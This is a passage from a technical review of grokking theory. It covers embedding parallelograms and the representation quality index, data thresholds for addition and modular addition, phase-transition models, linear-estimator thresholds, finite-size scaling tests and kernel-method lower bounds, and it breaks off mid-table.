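Suppose that 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set. The decoder then has to answer 14 for both E_6 + E_8 and E_5 + E_9. Liu and colleagues assume an ideal network, which gets every training pair right and whose decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. In such a network the two sums must be equal:

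E_6 + E_8 = E_5 + E_9.

In the same way, any two training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) with the same answer give E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n. Rearranging gives E_i − E_m = E_n − E_j, so the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram.

With enough of these equations, only one arrangement is left. An example from Liu and colleagues uses the numbers 0 to 5 and these seven training pairs (they give eight, but count 2 + 4 twice):

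- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 give E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, so 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2.
- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 give E_0 + E_4 = E_1 + E_3.
- 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 give E_1 + E_5 = E_2 + E_4 = 2E_3.

Solving these four equations gives E_k = a + kb, so the six numbers are evenly spaced along a line. Only the starting point a and the step b remain free. No amount of data can determine them, because shifting or stretching the whole line leaves every equation true.

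Even with evenly spaced embeddings, the network can answer a test pair correctly only if the training set contains another pair with the same sum. The seven pairs above have only the sums 2, 4 and 6, so the network could answer at most 8 of the 21 possible pairs. Fixing the arrangement of the embeddings is therefore a weaker condition than generalizing to the whole table.

### Measuring the arrangement

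To measure how well a trained network has arranged its embeddings, Liu and colleagues define the representation quality index:

RQI = (parallelograms present in the embeddings) / (parallelograms possible for the task).

A parallelogram counts as present if its two sums agree within a small tolerance. The RQI is 1 for evenly spaced embeddings and almost always 0 for random ones. The numbers 0 to 3 allow three parallelograms: 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. If their embeddings are 0, 1, 2 and 4, only the first holds, so the RQI is 1/3.

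Liu and colleagues also used the parallelograms to predict accuracy. They counted a pair as solved if it was in the training set or formed a parallelogram with a training pair. For p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings, the prediction agreed well with the accuracy of trained networks.

They don't expect this agreement to carry over to embeddings with many values. A network could place the numbers evenly along one dimension and leave the others random. The RQI would then be close to 0, yet the network could still generalize if its decoder ignored the random dimensions.

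### Why fewer examples mean slower learning

The equations describe where the embeddings end up. To describe how they get there, Liu and colleagues replace the network's real loss with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ_eff = (average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over the parallelograms in the training set) / Σ_k |E_k|².

The numerator measures how far the embeddings are from satisfying the equations. Dividing by the embeddings' total size rules out the trivial solution of shrinking them all to zero.

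The numerator is a sum of squares, so under gradient descent any arrangement of the embeddings is a mixture of patterns that evolve independently. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. These rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Two of them are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line doesn't change the loss. The third-smallest, λ₃, is the rate of the slowest pattern that has to disappear before the embeddings are evenly spaced, so the time this takes is proportional to 1/λ₃. In the simulations, the embeddings took about 3/λ₃ to settle into a line, which is long enough for this pattern to shrink to about 5% of its original size.

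The numbers 0 to 3 are enough to show how λ₃ depends on the data. The eigenvalues below leave out a factor that is the same in every row.

| Training pairs | Equations | λ₃ | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 | 3, of which 2 are independent | 2 | 1 |
| 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 + 2, 1 + 1 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The second training set fixes the same straight line as the first, but the embeddings take twice as long to reach it. In the last row, no equation includes the number 3, so its embedding can sit anywhere without raising the loss. A third pattern therefore has an eigenvalue of zero and never shrinks, which makes the theory's training time infinite.

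For a small table, the time is finite if the training set fixes the line and infinite if it doesn't, so it doesn't rise smoothly to infinity. As the training fraction falls, more training sets have a λ₃ of zero, and those that still fix the line tend to have a smaller λ₃. The median time becomes infinite once more than half the sets have a λ₃ of zero. The theory therefore gives longer times for smaller training fractions, as Power and colleagues measured, but it doesn't reproduce the steep rate they found, an increase of 40–50% for each percentage point cut from the training fraction.

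The theory also predicts that two training sets of the same size can lead to quite different delays. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) provides some evidence for this. With 40% of the S5 multiplication table used for training, changing the random split changed the delay by tens of thousands of steps.

### The threshold for ten numbers

For p = 10, Liu and colleagues calculated how likely a random training set is to fix the straight line. The probability changed sharply at a training fraction of around 0.4. They then trained networks at different fractions and recorded the number of steps until the RQI passed 0.95, which also changed sharply at around 0.4.

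A rough count, not in their paper, shows where the 0.4 comes from. Fixing ten embeddings with two free choices takes 10 − 2 = 8 independent equations. If several training pairs share an answer, the first gives no equation and each of the others gives one, so the number of equations is the number of training pairs minus the number of distinct sums among them.

At a training fraction of 0.4, the training set has 22 of the 55 pairs. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and a random set of 22 pairs includes 13.7 of them on average. That leaves an average of 22 − 13.7 = 8.3 equations, just over the 8 required. With 21 pairs, the average number of equations is 7.7, just under 8.

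Eight equations are necessary but not sufficient, because some may follow from others. An extreme case is a training set with all 28 pairs of the numbers 0 to 6. These pairs have 13 distinct sums and give 15 equations, but they leave the embeddings of 7, 8 and 9 free.

Accuracy is also not yet perfect at a training fraction of 0.4. Even if the embeddings are evenly spaced, 22 random training pairs will not cover every sum. By the same kind of count, the network could correctly answer about 81% of the whole table on average, and about 68% of the test pairs. The sums 0, 1, 17 and 18 each come from a single pair, so the network can't learn any of them from another pair. The match between theory and experiment concerns the arrangement of the embeddings, which the RQI measures.

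Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on S3, the group of six reorderings of three objects. They represented each reordering by a matrix of adjustable numbers and built matrix multiplication into the network. The fastest runs showed a transition at about half of the 36 products. A higher threshold than for addition makes sense, because the order of multiplication matters in S3. It takes three parallelograms to imply a fourth in S3, compared with two to imply a third for addition.

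### Larger tables

The same count works for larger tables. There are 2p − 1 possible sums, so 3p − 3 training pairs, or about 6/p of all pairs, always give at least the required p − 2 equations, even if every sum appears. A random training set misses some sums, so it needs only about 2.2p pairs on average, or about 4.4/p of all pairs.

| Numbers (p) | Unordered pairs in the table | Pairs that give p − 2 equations on average | Share of the table |
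|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 22 | 40% |
| 97 | 4,753 | about 210 | 4.4% |
| 113 | 6,441 | about 250 | 3.9% |

For large p, counting equations underestimates the number of examples needed. With 210 random pairs at p = 97, about one of the 97 numbers is missing from the training set, so the data cannot determine its embedding. For every number to appear, the training set needs roughly (p log p)/2 pairs, using the natural logarithm. The critical fraction should therefore eventually fall in proportion to (log p)/p. Yuandong Tian found the same form in trained networks, but with many more examples than the theory predicts.

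Networks trained on modular addition have needed several times as many pairs as the toy theory's count. The networks without attention in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* sum the two embeddings first, as the toy network does. At p = 97 they trained on 1,882 ordered pairs, which cover about 1,700 unordered ones, or eight times the count, although fewer might have been enough. In Varma and colleagues' long run at p = 113, the network generalized from 1,532 ordered pairs, or about 1,440 unordered ones, which is nearly six times the count. These ratios understate the gap, because modular addition has only p different answers, so the same number of training pairs would give more equations.

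The agreement at 0.4 is also less close than it looks. Liu and colleagues say that it fits Power and colleagues' experiments, and Tian and colleagues found no complete grokking on modular addition with 40% of the table but clear grokking with 45%. Those percentages count ordered pairs, whereas the toy model ignores order. By the model's count, 40% and 45% of the table cover about 64% and 70% of the pairs. The experiments also used moduli much larger than 10, for which the theory predicts a far lower threshold.

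Part of the gap probably comes from information already built into the toy network. *GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) measures the required data in bits. Its networks learned relations between 30 items, such as whether two numbers are equal modulo 3. Sorting 30 items into three classes takes 30 × log₂ 3 ≈ 48 bits, and each yes-or-no training example supplies at most one bit. Because many examples repeat known information, the paper's formula requires about 108 examples, or 12% of the 900 possible pairs, to determine 90% of the relation.

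Trained networks roughly followed this prediction but needed somewhat more data. Baek and colleagues attribute part of the excess to an "inductive gap", the information needed to learn what kind of relation the data follow. They narrowed the gap by building more of the relation's structure into the network. For equality modulo 3, the best design passed the squared difference of the two embeddings to a decoder with no hidden layers. The toy network for addition has a similar advantage, since it adds the embeddings by design. A transformer has to use the same examples to learn both its embeddings and how to combine its inputs.

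### Why the equations fail for modular addition

Liu and colleagues suggest that their analysis also covers modular addition, but the exact equations can't hold there. Modulo 5, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same sum, so the step from the embedding of 0 to that of 1 must equal the step from 1 to 2. Similar pairs make all the other steps equal too, including the one from 4 back to 0. Five equal steps that return to the starting point must each be zero, so all five embeddings would coincide and the network couldn't distinguish the residues.

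The circular solution avoids this because its decoder is not ideal in the theory's sense. When the residues modulo 5 are spaced 72° apart on a circle, the three pairs with the answer 3 have different midpoints, but all three midpoints are on one line through the center. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is on the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 3 is in the same direction from the center, at 0.31 of the radius, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is in the opposite direction, at 0.81 of the radius. Each of the other answers has its own line, so a decoder can read the answer from the line and ignore the distance from the center.

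Liu and colleagues recognize this limitation. Their theory uses Euclidean distance between sums of embeddings, whereas a trained decoder may give the same answer for every point in a "pizza slice" of the plane. They suggest measuring distance as the decoder does, but do not work out how many training examples would then be needed.

Later work replaces the straight line with an arrangement that suits the task. Jeong and colleagues use only a group's multiplication table to calculate a low-dimensional subspace that the embeddings should reach. For modular addition, it consists of the cosines and sines of the Fourier solution. For S5, it has 16 of the 120 dimensions. When they confined the embeddings to this subspace from the start, the median time to grok fell from 64,050 steps to 150. This strongly supports the idea that the delay is the time training takes to arrange the embeddings. It doesn't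 show that the right arrangement lowers the critical training-set size, because networks without the constraint also generalized from the same 40% of the table.

Another option is to keep the equations but require them to hold only approximately. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a one-layer transformer on modular addition. It argues that a network can answer a test pair only if there is a training pair nearby in the table, and derives a minimum training fraction of

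2 log p / C,

where C is the number of table entries within a certain distance of a given one. If that distance stays fixed, the required fraction rises with p, contrary to Yuandong Tian's measurements.

Distance in the table also depends on how the residues are numbered, which the network is never given. Doubling every residue modulo 97 gives the same addition table with different names, but 3 and 4 become 6 and 8, which aren't neighbors. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), networks trained on ten randomly renamed versions of addition modulo 97 generalized in all 30 runs, so generalization can't depend on closeness in the original numbering.

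The same 2026 paper proves that, for addition and every other finite commutative group, any fixed training fraction suffices once the table is large enough. The proof covers networks with the smallest weights that still answer the training pairs correctly by a set margin, and it does not depend on a straight-line arrangement of the embeddings. At least for these idealized networks, the critical fraction therefore shrinks towards zero, as the toy theory predicts.

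### A decoder that memorizes

The effective loss contains no decoder, so it has no component that could memorize the training data. Liu and colleagues derive it from a linear decoder that learns infinitely slowly, although the equations assume a decoder that has already fitted the training data. When they trained networks with a real decoder, the networks usually formed fewer parallelograms than the training set implied. A fast decoder increased this shortfall, which is consistent with their phase diagrams.

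Having enough equations therefore doesn't guarantee that training will reach the right arrangement. In *Omnigrok*'s analysis of this network, the training sets of 25 and 35 pairs were not enough, although they made up 45% and 64% of the table, both above the 40% threshold.

Baek and colleagues added a simple form of competition between the embeddings and the decoder. They consider two inputs that should have the same output, with embeddings a distance 2r apart, and a linear decoder. If a is the decoder's sensitivity to the difference between them, then

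da/dt = −2η_A a r² and dr/dt = −η_x a² r,

where η_A and η_x are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. Training can remove the error by bringing the embeddings together (r = 0) or by making the decoder ignore their difference (a = 0). Baek and colleagues identify the first outcome with generalization and the second with memorization. The quantity a²/(2η_A) − r²/η_x stays constant, so its sign at the start decides which one happens.

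If a and r start out random and equally spread, the embeddings come together with probability

(2/π) arctan √(η_x / (2η_A)).

This is about 39% when the learning rates are equal, 91% when the embeddings learn 100 times faster than the decoder, and 4.5% when the decoder learns 100 times faster. The formula fits the idea that a fast decoder memorizes, but the experiments don't clearly confirm the formula. It depends on the ratio of the learning rates, while the rule Baek and colleagues draw from their trained networks limits the product of the rates. The formula also leaves out the number of training examples, so it can't explain how competition would change the critical training-set size.

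Varma and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' theory covers only a special case, ordinary addition with a network of limited capacity, and does not explain semi-grokking. The theory can readily explain middling accuracy alone. A training set with slightly too few equations fixes some of the parallelograms but not others, so the network could answer some of the test pairs. But the theory can't easily explain the run described earlier, in which accuracy stayed middling for a long time and then suddenly jumped to 100%. The training set, and therefore the equations, did not change during that time, and the patterns in the effective loss fade smoothly rather than persisting and then vanishing.

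The theory can't explain ungrokking, because evenly spaced embeddings satisfy the equations from every possible training set. Their effective loss therefore stays at zero no matter how few training examples remain.

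## Solvable models and the order of the phase transition

In the toy theory of the embeddings, there is only one good arrangement, and the data either determine it or don't. In Varma and colleagues' account, there are two competing solutions, and the preferred one changes at the threshold at convergence. Physicists call such a change a first-order phase transition, as distinct from a continuous transition, in which one state gradually turns into another. The difference affects how researchers can measure the threshold, because near a first-order transition a network may stay in the worse solution for a very long time.

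### Sudden and gradual transitions

An order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, as density distinguishes water from steam. For modular addition, it could be the strength of the Fourier components in the weights, which is close to zero in a memorizing network and large in one that computes the rule.

Let x be the order parameter, and suppose that training eventually takes the network to the lowest point of some function of x. The function also depends on a setting h, which could measure how far the training set is above its critical size. One function with a first-order transition is

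F(x) = x²(1 − x)² − h x²(3 − 2x).

For h between −1/3 and 1/3, F has a minimum at x = 0 (memorizing) and another at x = 1 (generalizing), with a barrier between them. Since F(0) = 0 and F(1) = −h, the lowest point jumps from x = 0 to x = 1 as h increases past zero.

A function with a continuous transition is

G(x) = x⁴ − 2hx², for x ≥ 0.

Its lowest point is at 0 when h is negative and at √h when h is positive, so the lowest point moves away from zero without a jump as h increases. The power of h, here 1/2, is called a critical exponent.

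| h | Lowest point of F | Lowest point of G |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.09 | 1 | 0.3 |

The transition is sharp only in a large system. If training includes random noise, the network visits each value of x with a probability of roughly e^(−dF(x)), where d is the size of the system. At h = 0.01, the generalizing minimum is only about 1.1 times as likely as the memorizing one when d = 10, but about 22,000 times as likely when d = 1,000.

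### A two-layer network with a cubic rule

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive a function of this kind for networks whose two layers both learn. In their first model, each input is a list of d random numbers, and the correct answer depends on only one direction in that d-dimensional space. If z is the input's component along this direction, the answer is

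y = z + ε(z³ − 3z).

The network has N hidden units. Each takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the results. To learn the cubic part efficiently, the network has to align the units' input weights with the direction that the cubic part depends on.

Training combines gradient descent, weight decay and random noise of strength σ², and it continues until equilibrium. At that point the weights still fluctuate, but their statistics no longer change. The order parameter is the overlap Φ between a unit's input weights and the correct direction. Its probability is proportional to e^(−S), where

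S = d [Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) R(Φ)].

The first term is the cost of the overlap under weight decay, with σ_w² setting how large the input weights can easily become. R(Φ) measures how much a unit with overlap Φ helps to remove the error that the network still makes. The number u sets the balance between the two:

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples and σ_a² sets the scale of the output weights. More data or less noise raises u, which makes it more worthwhile for a unit to align with the correct direction.

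For ε = −0.3, Rubin and colleagues find a transition near u = 30.2. As u rises, the network goes through three phases:

- At first, every unit's overlap fluctuates around zero. The network learns much of the linear part of the rule but little of the cubic part.
- Just above the transition, some units still fluctuate around zero while others have an overlap close to 1 or −1.
- At still higher u, all the units align with the correct direction.

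The mixed phase resembles steam condensing in a shrinking container, where forming droplets lowers the pressure and so slows further condensation. In the network, aligned units reduce the remaining error, so aligning another unit reduces it by less. The two kinds of minimum therefore stay equally deep over a range of u, while the share of aligned units grows. Each unit's overlap jumps, but the network's output changes gradually, so a gradual rise in accuracy does not rule out a first-order transition.

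To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks with n = 3,000, d = 150 and N = 700 and varied the noise σ². The cubic part began to appear at about σ² = 0.18. With their output-weight scale of σ_a² = 8/700, this corresponds to u ≈ 30.2, as predicted. The transition sharpened when they scaled up the whole system. By their estimate, an infinitely wide network, whose hidden features stay fixed, would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

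### Wider networks need more data

Setting u to 30.2 and solving for n gives the critical number of examples in this model:

n_c = σ² √(30.2 dN/σ_a²).

If everything else stays fixed, n_c grows as the square root of the width. However, the experiment used σ_a² = 8/N, and if an experimenter keeps that rule while changing the width, n_c grows in proportion to N instead. With the settings above and σ² = 0.18, the formula gives:

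| Width N | Critical n with σ_a² fixed at 8/700 | Critical n with σ_a² = 8/N |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,400 | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| 2,800 | 6,000 | 12,000 |

Wider networks need more data because each unit supplies a smaller share of the output and so gains less by aligning. The square root is an approximation because the error left before the transition also depends on n, which shifts the critical value of u somewhat.

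In a separate experiment with 600 examples and ε = −1.2, Rubin and colleagues varied only the network width. Networks with 2,800 hidden units did not learn the cubic part, but narrower ones began to, and the mixed phase was clear at 700 units. This supports the direction of the prediction, although three widths are too few to confirm its square-root form. Huang and colleagues found the opposite trend in transformers on modular addition, but the architectures and tasks differ, and their transformers were not trained to this kind of equilibrium.

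### Modular addition at equilibrium

The second model is Gromov's two-layer network with a squaring activation. Rubin and colleagues give it the entire addition table, so the transition they calculate occurs at a critical noise level, not a critical training-set size.

The symmetries of the table let them treat each frequency separately. Suppose that a unit's weights for both operands contain a wave of the same frequency with amplitude r. The function that decides whether the wave survives is then proportional to

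p (r² − u a² r⁴ + (γ/3) r⁶), with u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴).

Here a is the share of the correct output that the network is still missing, and γ is the strength of an extra penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit.

This formula shows why the waves can't grow gradually from nothing. A unit can help with the answer only by multiplying a wave from one operand by a wave from the other, so the benefit grows as r⁴, while the weight decay penalty grows as r². For a weak enough wave, the penalty exceeds the benefit. The state without waves therefore remains a minimum however large u is, and the generalizing minimum has to appear some distance away from it.

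For p = 401 and N = 1,000, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the mixed phase begins when the noise falls to σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the missing share of the output falls by about 30%. The extra penalty is not part of ordinary training, but they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one.

The model suggests why features affect the amount of data needed. Before the transition, the network treats all (p − 1)² pairs of nonzero frequencies alike, with no bias toward waves that have the same frequency for both operands. Rubin and colleagues argue that it would therefore need on the order of p² examples, essentially the whole table.

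The main limitation of both models is that the theory replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. This removes the gap between training and test performance, so the theory predicts which features a network has at equilibrium but not how long it memorizes before learning them. The number of examples n matters only through the ratio n/σ², so halving σ² has the same effect as doubling the data, which can't be true of a network that has memorized a small training set.

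Delays did appear in the experiment with 600 examples, which ran for 7 million epochs. In the networks with 700 hidden units, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. A first-order change in the features can therefore accompany grokking, but the theory doesn't derive the delay from that change.

### Linear models with exact thresholds

A threshold can arise without two competing solutions. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) find one in linear regression, where a student model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model that computes a fixed weighted sum of d random inputs.

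With fewer than d examples, some directions in the input space don't appear in the training set. Training never changes the student's weights along these directions, so a share 1 − n/d of the initial test error remains. With d = 1,000 and n = 600, this is 40%. With more than d examples, every direction appears and the error eventually vanishes, so the threshold at convergence is n = d.

Just above the threshold, learning is very slow because the examples barely vary along some directions. For large d, the error along the slowest direction shrinks at a rate proportional to

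(1 − √(d/n))².

With d = 1,000, this error takes about 33 times as long to shrink with 1,111 examples as with 2,000, and about 3,500 times as long with 1,010. The training loss falls sooner than the test loss because errors along these directions hardly affect the model's answers on the training examples.

Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its error is below a cutoff. Test accuracy can then rise suddenly, long after training accuracy, even though the test loss falls smoothly and nothing special happens to the student model when accuracy jumps. They conclude that the jump in their setup is an artifact of how they measure accuracy. Modular addition has discrete answers, but test accuracy there can also make a smoother change in the network look more abrupt than it is.

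Weight decay doesn't change this threshold. Below it, decay removes the student's random starting weights along the unseen directions, which halves the remaining error. It can't recover the teacher's weights along those directions, because the examples contain no information about them.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* derives a threshold with a different geometric cause. In its main task, one input feature identifies an example's class and the other d features are noise. A linear classifier can fit the training set from the noise alone if the noise vectors, after flipping the sign of those in one class, all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. Training then increases the weights on the noise along with the useful weight, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If there is no such plane, the noise weights stop growing while the useful weight keeps growing, and test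 accuracy approaches 100%.

A theorem by Wendel gives the probability that random points lie on one side of such a plane:

| Training examples | Probability for d = 100 | Probability for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8d | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 2d | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2d | 9% | Nearly 0% |

In the limit of large d, the threshold is exactly n = 2d. Just above it, the noise vectors almost fit on one side of a plane. If the noise is strong, the classifier quickly acquires large noise weights. The useful weight grows only with the logarithm of time, so it takes a very long time to outweigh them. This delay grows without bound as n falls towards 2d.

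Final performance changes continuously with n in both linear models. In regression, the remaining error 1 − n/d falls to zero as n reaches d. In classification, accuracy rises to 100% as n reaches 2d. Neither threshold applies directly to modular addition, because a linear model of one-hot inputs can't represent the rule. But these models show that a sharp threshold and a very long delay near it don't establish a first-order transition.

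Other work has found grokking without neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between inputs. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay).

### A continuous transition in training time

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, also solve linear classifiers, but their transition happens during training. In the simplest case, each input is a number, which is at least g for positive examples and at most −g for negative ones. The classifier learns a boundary b and makes no test errors once b is between −g and g.

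Training moves b towards a final value, and the test error reaches zero when b enters the gap. Shortly before that, the error is proportional to the time remaining, so the critical exponent is 1. In a version with D-dimensional inputs spread evenly inside two balls, the exponent is (D + 1)/2. Žunkovič and Ilievski therefore describe grokking as a second-order, or continuous, transition. Their result is compatible with that of Rubin and colleagues, who vary data, noise or width at equilibrium and measure the weights instead of the test error.

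The one-dimensional model has no critical training-set size. Without regularization, the final boundary is the average of the training inputs. With g = 0.4 and exponentially distributed inputs, the probability that this average falls inside the gap is 64% for two examples of each class and about 93% for ten. As the training set grows, the average varies less and the probability rises smoothly.

Weight decay of strength λ divides the final boundary by 1 + λ, which moves it closer to the correct value of zero. Decay therefore reduces the data needed even after unlimited training, unlike in Varma and colleagues' theory. However, in a network that can either memorize or compute a rule, weight decay does not pull the solution directly towards the correct answer in this way.

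### Using the modulus as system size

If grokking is a real phase transition, the change in trained networks should become sharper as the system grows. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* tests this with transformers on modular addition, using the modulus p as the system size. The first sweep covered 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 15% to 80%. The second covered six primes from 149 to 397 at fractions from 36% to 46%. Each combination ran with 50 seeds for up to 40,000 steps.

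The order parameter m compares the variance of the network's internal activations along their five strongest directions with the variance along all the others. It rises when the activations concentrate on a few directions, as they do when a network learns the Fourier solution. For each modulus and fraction, the study calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over seeds. This resembles the Binder cumulant, which physicists use to locate phase transitions. At a transition, U should have the same value for systems of every size, so curves of U against the training fraction should all cross at one point. The curves crossed near a fraction of 39% in the first sweep and 41.8% in the second, with no significant drift as p increased.

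The alternative is a smooth crossover, which stays gradual however large the system becomes. Near a true transition, the peak in the variation of m between seeds should keep growing with p, whereas in a crossover it should level off. The study fitted a power law and a levelling-off curve to the peak heights and compared them by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. A difference of more than 10 usually counts as strong evidence, but the comparison excludes only one levelling-off formula, and each modulus contributes one peak.

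The study could not determine whether the transition is first-order. At a first-order transition, the lowest value of U should become clearly negative. Extrapolating the second sweep to infinite p gives −0.67 ± 0.11, but the first sweep gives 0.001 ± 0.157, which fits a continuous transition better. A first-order transition should also split the seeds into two groups, one with low m and one with high m, but the seeds formed a single group at the two largest moduli.

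A few unusual seeds could also make U negative. Suppose m is 1 for 10% of the seeds and close to 0 for the rest. Then ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩ are both about 0.1, and U is 1 − 0.1/0.03 ≈ −2.3. So U could fall below zero without two equally stable phases if a small minority of networks happened to generalize before step 40,000. One of the study's tests for separate groups would miss such a minority because it requires the groups to be similar in size.

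The crossings also conflict with Yuandong Tian's measurements, in which the critical fraction fell as the modulus grew. The fixed step limit may explain part of the difference. With batches of 512, 40,000 steps give about 18,000 passes through 40% of the table at p = 53, but only about 325 at p = 397. If networks at large moduli more often reached the limit before generalizing, the measured threshold would stay high even as the threshold at convergence fell. Training for a fixed number of passes, or for many more steps, could show whether the crossings stay near 40%.

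### Hysteresis or unfinished training?

In a first-order transition, the measured threshold can depend on where the system starts, an effect physicists call hysteresis. With the function F above, a network that starts at x = 0 and can't cross the barrier stays there until h reaches 1/3, when that minimum disappears, while one that starts at x = 1 stays there until h falls to −1/3. Neither threshold is the true crossing, which is at h = 0.

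In Varma and colleagues' experiments, networks that had already grokked similarly kept the rule on training sets too small for new networks to learn it from. If hysteresis is the reason, the crossing lies between the two measured thresholds. But unfinished training could produce the same pattern without any barrier.

The linear regression model with weight decay has only one best solution, so a student that starts with random weights and one that starts with the teacher's weights must eventually reach the same result. Just above n = d, the random student needs an extremely long time to get there, while the other starts close to the answer. An experimenter who stopped both early would measure a different threshold for each, and the gap between them would close with longer training.

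The same equations predict a form of ungrokking. If a student starts with the teacher's weights and then trains on fewer than d examples, weight decay gradually erases its weights along the unseen directions. The threshold doesn't depend on the strength of the decay, and weaker decay only slows the process. Without decay, the student would keep the rule on any training set, because nothing would change its weights. Levi and colleagues do not discuss retraining, but their model, which has only one solution and no barrier, reproduces much of what Varma and colleagues observed.

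Varma and colleagues' longest run has a long plateau in test accuracy and a sudden drop in parameter norm. A barrier fits this pattern better than the linear models, which don't produce it because their errors shrink steadily. The plateau could still have a different cause, such as a slow change in a part of the network that nobody measured.

Rubin and colleagues' formula for modular addition contains a barrier whose height is proportional to the modulus p. Under random noise, the time to cross a barrier typically grows exponentially with its height, so at a large modulus a network that started without waves might never reach equilibrium. Real networks do grok at large moduli, often quickly when trained on half the addition table. Either their barriers are much lower than the formula implies, or gradient descent follows a path around them. The equilibrium theory doesn't describe the path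 that training takes, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

The finite-size study can't settle the question either, since all its networks started from random weights. A more direct test would start with a grokked network, remove training examples in small steps until it lost the rule, and then put them back in the same steps. If the rule returned only at a larger training-set size than the one where it disappeared, the experimenter could repeat the cycle with ten times as much training per step. In the linear model, the gap between the two sizes would shrink steadily towards zero with more training per step, whereas a high barrier would leave the gap almost unchanged.

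The variation between seeds would provide another test. When a system needs random noise to cross a barrier, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about as large as its mean, whereas in the linear models the training set mostly determines the time. An experimenter could train many networks on the same examples, with different starting weights and enough time for nearly all of them to generalize. A standard deviation close to the mean would favor a barrier, though differences in the starting weights could also spread out the waiting times. Restarting several copies of one memorizing network with different training noise would remove that complication.

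## Proved sample bounds for modular addition

The equilibrium models describe which solution training favors, but not whether a network reaches it. The proved results on modular addition have a similar gap. Theorists have proved parts of two claims: that the training pairs contain enough information to determine the rule, and that a network that fits those pairs with small weights also gets the others right. The evidence that training finds such a network comes mostly from experiments.

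### Every residue has to appear

As in the toy theory of the embeddings, a network can't learn where a residue belongs unless the residue appears in a training pair. The same limit applies to any learner given the residues as unrelated symbols. A learner that knew in advance that the data came from an addition table could place one missing residue by elimination, but it couldn't tell two missing residues apart.

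The size of this floor follows from simple arithmetic, not from a published theorem. A random set of n pairs contains 2n operands, so it misses a given residue with a probability of about e^(−2n/p). The expected number of missing residues is p e^(−2n/p), which falls to one at

n = (p/2) ln p.

For p = 113, this is about 267 of the 12,769 pairs, or 2.1% of the table. Reducing the chance of missing any residue to about 1% takes roughly 527 pairs. A network could pass a 95% accuracy cutoff with two residues missing, since they affect only 3.5% of the table. About 228 random pairs are enough to leave only two missing.

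The minimum training-set size is higher for a network like Gromov's, which has separate weights for the first and second operands, because each residue must appear in both positions. With p ln p pairs (534 at p = 113), each position is still missing one residue on average.

Trained networks have needed many more pairs than the lower bound of 267. Even Varma and colleagues' long run used 1,532, almost six times as many.

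Even a large training set is consistent with many tables besides the addition table, including one that differs from it in a single unseen answer. A learner can therefore infer the rule from the data only if it is biased toward some solutions over others. The bias of a kernel method is almost no help on this task.

### What fixed features cannot learn

The limit for the kernel regime mentioned earlier, at least a constant fraction of the table, holds for any kernel machine that treats all residues alike and keeps its measure of similarity fixed. The proof in *Why Do You Grok?* has four steps:

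1. Shuffle the names of the first operands, the second operands and the answers. All the symbols' weights start from the same random distribution, and gradient descent treats them alike, so the learner does equally well on average on the renamed table.
2. The learner's average error on ordinary addition therefore equals its average error over all the renamed tables.
3. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of functions that it fixes before seeing the data. Each training pair contributes p of these functions, one for each candidate answer, so training on n pairs can adjust only np coefficients.
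4. The full target consists of p³ numbers, one score for every pair and candidate. The renamed tables point in nearly all directions of this p³-dimensional space about equally, so np fixed functions can reproduce only about np/p³ = n/p² of the target on average.

The last step is like projecting a random arrow in three-dimensional space onto a fixed plane. The plane has two of the three dimensions, so the projection keeps, on average, two thirds of the arrow's squared length.

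The theorem compares the method's squared loss over the whole table with the loss from giving every candidate a score of zero. The ratio is on average at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p²) e^(2/(p−1)).

Here are the values for p = 113, alongside the loss of a learner that memorizes its training pairs and gives zero scores everywhere else:

| Training fraction | Least possible loss for the kernel method | Loss from memorizing alone |
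|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9% | 90% |
| 30% | 68.6% | 70% |
| 50% | 48.2% | 50% |
| 70% | 27.9% | 30% |

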